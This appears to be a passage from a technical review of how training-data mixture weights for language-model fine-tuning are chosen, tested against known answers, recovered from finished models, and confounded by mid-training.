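Suppose the best weight for source A is 0.6, and any other weight w adds 0.2(w − 0.6)² to the loss. A developer trains one model at each of five weights and keeps the weight that gives the lowest measured loss. Random starting parameters and data order make the loss vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.008. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of this size for 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens.

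| Weight of A | True increase in loss | Chance that the developer picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.008 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0.002 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 8% |

The developer misses the best weight about two times in three, but this raises the loss by only 0.002 on average, so the search still finds a good model. The developer would need 128 runs at each weight for the gap in loss between weights 0.5 and 0.6 to be twice its standard error.

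A gap this small is realistic for SFT. In the loss formula Li and colleagues fitted for three sources, equal weights gave a total loss only 0.002 above the minimum. Benchmark scores can also differ little between mixtures. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Masiha and colleagues' rerun of ScaleBiO gave 86% of the weight to UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, while HG-MS gave 94% to MathInstruct. The resulting models scored 79.62 and 80.86 on GSM8K, compared with 78.08 for equal weights. With 1,319 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the test can hardly distinguish the two very different learned mixtures.

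*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes a finer test, with a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on plain text instead of instructions. The researchers mixed general web text with either WikiText or PubMed and varied the shares in steps of 5 percentage points. With WikiText, the best mixture had 85% web text, which was significantly better than 90% but not significantly better than 80%. With PubMed, the best mixture had 80% web text, and both neighboring mixtures were significantly worse.

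These significance tests resampled the validation set 10,000 times, so they account for noise from evaluating a model on limited text but not from retraining it. Both curves also had a small bump at 75% web text, where the loss was higher than at 70% or 80%. The researchers regard the bump as a local irregularity, but retraining noise could easily produce one, in which case the PubMed optimum may be less certain than it looks.

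### Two sources with a known best mixture

Pan and colleagues designed small SFT tests with known answers, using GPT-2 (124 million parameters). In the denoising test, one source had 1,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, and the other had 9,000 examples whose responses had been replaced with a single period. The validation data were all ordinary examples, so the correct weights were 1 for the first source and 0 for the second.

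In the language test, the sources were 40,000 Chinese examples and 40,000 English examples, and the validation data were 60% Chinese. The correct weights should therefore be 0.6 for Chinese and 0.4 for English. With those weights, the training loss and the validation loss measure the same thing, so a model that fully minimizes one also minimizes the other. This holds only with plenty of data and complete training. In a short run, a different mixture might do better, for example if the model learns one language more slowly.

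Pan and colleagues report that ScaleBiO gave the corrupted data very little weight and came close to the 6:4 ratio. Masiha and colleagues repeated both tests with several methods:

| Test | Method | Weight of clean or Chinese data | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (correct: 1) | Equal weights | 0.500 | 2.571 | 2.610 |
| | ScaleBiO | 0.922 | 2.336 | 2.443 |
| | Single copy | 0.930 | 2.427 | 2.454 |
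| | HG-MS | 0.962 | 2.403 | 2.437 |
| Language (correct: 0.6) | Equal weights | 0.500 | 2.430 | 2.407 |
| | ScaleBiO | 0.623 | 2.339 | 2.371 |
| | Single copy | 0.540 | 2.327 | 2.307 |
| | HG-MS | 0.514 | 2.323 | 2.298 |

All the methods moved the weights in the right direction, but in both tests the method with the lowest validation loss did not come closest to the correct weights. In the denoising test, ScaleBiO had the lowest validation loss, but HG-MS recovered the weights best. In the language test, HG-MS had the lowest validation loss and ScaleBiO recovered the weights best.

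In the language test, HG-MS moved the Chinese share by only 1.4 percentage points, yet its test loss was 0.109 lower than with equal weights. Such a small change in the mixture can hardly explain that difference. The improvement probably came from how HG-MS trained the model, since it had its own tuned learning rate and batch size and kept the better of two copies of the model at each step.

These tests are also easier than real mixing problems. There are only two sources, and responses that consist of a single period are much easier to detect than subtly wrong ones. Even in the denoising test, no method can return a weight of exactly zero, because all of them compute weights with a formula that always gives positive numbers. How close the weight gets to zero depends partly on how long the search runs. The table has only one result per method and no measure of variation between seeds.

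In a third test, on data quality, Pan and colleagues combined 9,000 Alpaca examples with 1,000 that had the same kind of instructions but better responses, written by GPT-4. ScaleBiO raised the weight of the GPT-4 data well above its 10% share. The validation examples also had responses from GPT-4, so the method may have detected a matching style rather than higher quality.

#### Chosen and rejected responses

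Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, ran a similar test with preference data. They split HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses, into a group of chosen responses and a group of rejected ones. The validation set had only chosen responses, so a good method should give the chosen group more weight. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

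The method treats fine-tuning as a black box. It changes one source's weight by a small amount s, fine-tunes again, and divides the change in the model's parameters by s. It then combines the result with the gradient of the validation loss to estimate how the weight affects that loss. Each full update requires one fine-tuned model per source plus one more, so three for two groups and 20 for the Tülu 3 datasets.

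The training loss fell about as far as it did with three methods that can use the fine-tuning objective directly, but this doesn't show whether the weights moved toward the chosen group. The test also has an expected direction for the weights but no exact correct values, because both groups contain responses to the same prompts, and rejected responses can still help the model predict chosen ones.

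The data are preference pairs, but Qiu and colleagues used the ordinary SFT loss on both groups, so this does not test preference training. With DPO, they could not have weighted the two halves of a pair separately.

### Recovering the mixture from a finished model

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) works backward from a fine-tuned model to estimate the mixture that produced it. It assumes that an investigator has the model before and after fine-tuning and some labeled examples from each source, but no record of the training run.

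1. Average the parameters of the two models in 15 different proportions, which gives a series of artificial checkpoints between them.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient on every labeled example and measure how far a step on that example would move the model toward its fine-tuned version.
3. Rescale these scores and average them by source. Sources that made up more of the training data should have higher scores.
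4. Convert the scores to weights, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

Huang and colleagues tested this on the older language model BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They used four text classification datasets with 3 to 10 classes and treated each class as a source. For each dataset, they fine-tuned both models on 40 known mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table shows the average error per weight, with the best version of WARP in each case.

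| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal weights | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Membership inference uses how much fine-tuning lowered each example's loss to guess whether that example was in the training data, then counts the guesses for each source. WARP with the trained network had the lowest average error, but membership inference did better on two of the four datasets for each model. On the ten-class dataset, WARP's error for GPT-2 was 0.063, barely below the 0.069 from guessing equal weights.

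The accuracy depended little on training length. On a four-class news dataset, the error for GPT-2 was 0.130 after 9 epochs, 0.147 after 12 and 0.124 after 18.

A mixture evidently leaves a trace in a model's parameters, at least in this setting. But classes within one dataset are quite different from the sources in a collection like Tülu 3. One-star and five-star reviews call for different answers, so changing their proportions may directly shift which answer the model favors, whereas two chat datasets could leave almost the same trace. Training the network also requires models fine-tuned on known mixtures of the same sources. Huang and colleagues trained it on 32 such models at a time and tested it on the other eight.

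Even perfect recovery would give an investigator only the mixture weights, not the effect of any source on the model's behavior.

### Differences that come from mid-training

Earlier training stages shape a model before SFT, so their effects can be mistaken for effects of the SFT data. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, examined this with five kinds of reasoning task: ciphers, invented math operations, formal logic, counterfactual questions and puzzles. They mid-trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 mixtures of these tasks, with five seeds per mixture, then fine-tuned the resulting models on SFT data weighted toward the tasks that had received too little mid-training data.

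The reweighted SFT raised accuracy in 116 of 120 combinations of mixture and task, by an average of 4.32 points. Each of the 24 mixtures has ten pairs of tasks, which gives 240 gaps in accuracy between tasks. The reweighted data closed none of these gaps by a 5-point criterion and 30 by a criterion based on a 10% ratio. If the same gains had been assigned to the tasks at random, about 14 gaps would have closed by the first criterion and about 78 by the second.

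Dividing the SFT data equally among the tasks gave almost the same results as using the new weights, so the weights contributed little to the gains. Stronger reweighting closed 12 of 60 gaps by the 5-point criterion, but it reduced the average gain from 4.34 to 2.26 points.

Mid-training did not cause all of these gaps. Before any of this training, the base model already answered 83.6% of the counterfactual questions correctly but only 3.6% of the puzzles. The reweighted SFT was also fairly weak. In a separate experiment, Xu and Zheng gave a few models a regular SFT stage with the same balanced data each time, and it had much larger effects:

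| Mid-training data | Overall accuracy, before → after SFT | Math operations, before → after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 → 64.1 | 60.4 → 88.8 |
| Mostly ciphers, no operations | 36.6 → 64.8 | 33.2 → 94.0 |
| Equal shares | 56.3 → 64.8 | 77.2 → 86.0 |
| Shares chosen from fitted curves | 58.2 → 67.3 | 78.0 → 87.4 |

Before SFT, the model trained mostly on cipher data was about 20 points behind the one trained on equal shares, but afterwards their overall accuracy was the same. SFT can therefore remove some differences left by mid-training, even though the reweighted data failed to close the gaps between tasks. The mid-training mixture could still affect the final model, since curves fitted to the mid-training results predicted the overall accuracy of six new mixtures after SFT and reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.967.

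The problem for attribution is clearest in the operations scores, which the same SFT data raised by 28.4, 60.8, 8.8 and 9.4 points, depending on the mid-training. An estimate of the data's effect from only one of these starting models would be precise but could be badly wrong for another.

Leaving operations out of mid-training also looked very harmful before SFT but not afterwards. The test did not isolate the effect of removing operations, because the shares of the other tasks changed too. Mid-training on general web text alone also lowered accuracy, so the missing data can't explain the whole drop.

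Xu and Zheng measured reasoning accuracy, but the same problem could arise with safety or style. If a model already declines harmful requests after mid-training, removing the safety data from SFT may change little, whatever its learned weight. Researchers could test this by retraining from one checkpoint with and without the safety data, using several seeds, and comparing the change in refusals with the data's learned weight. Repeating the test from a checkpoint with different mid-training would show how much the effect depends on the starting model.
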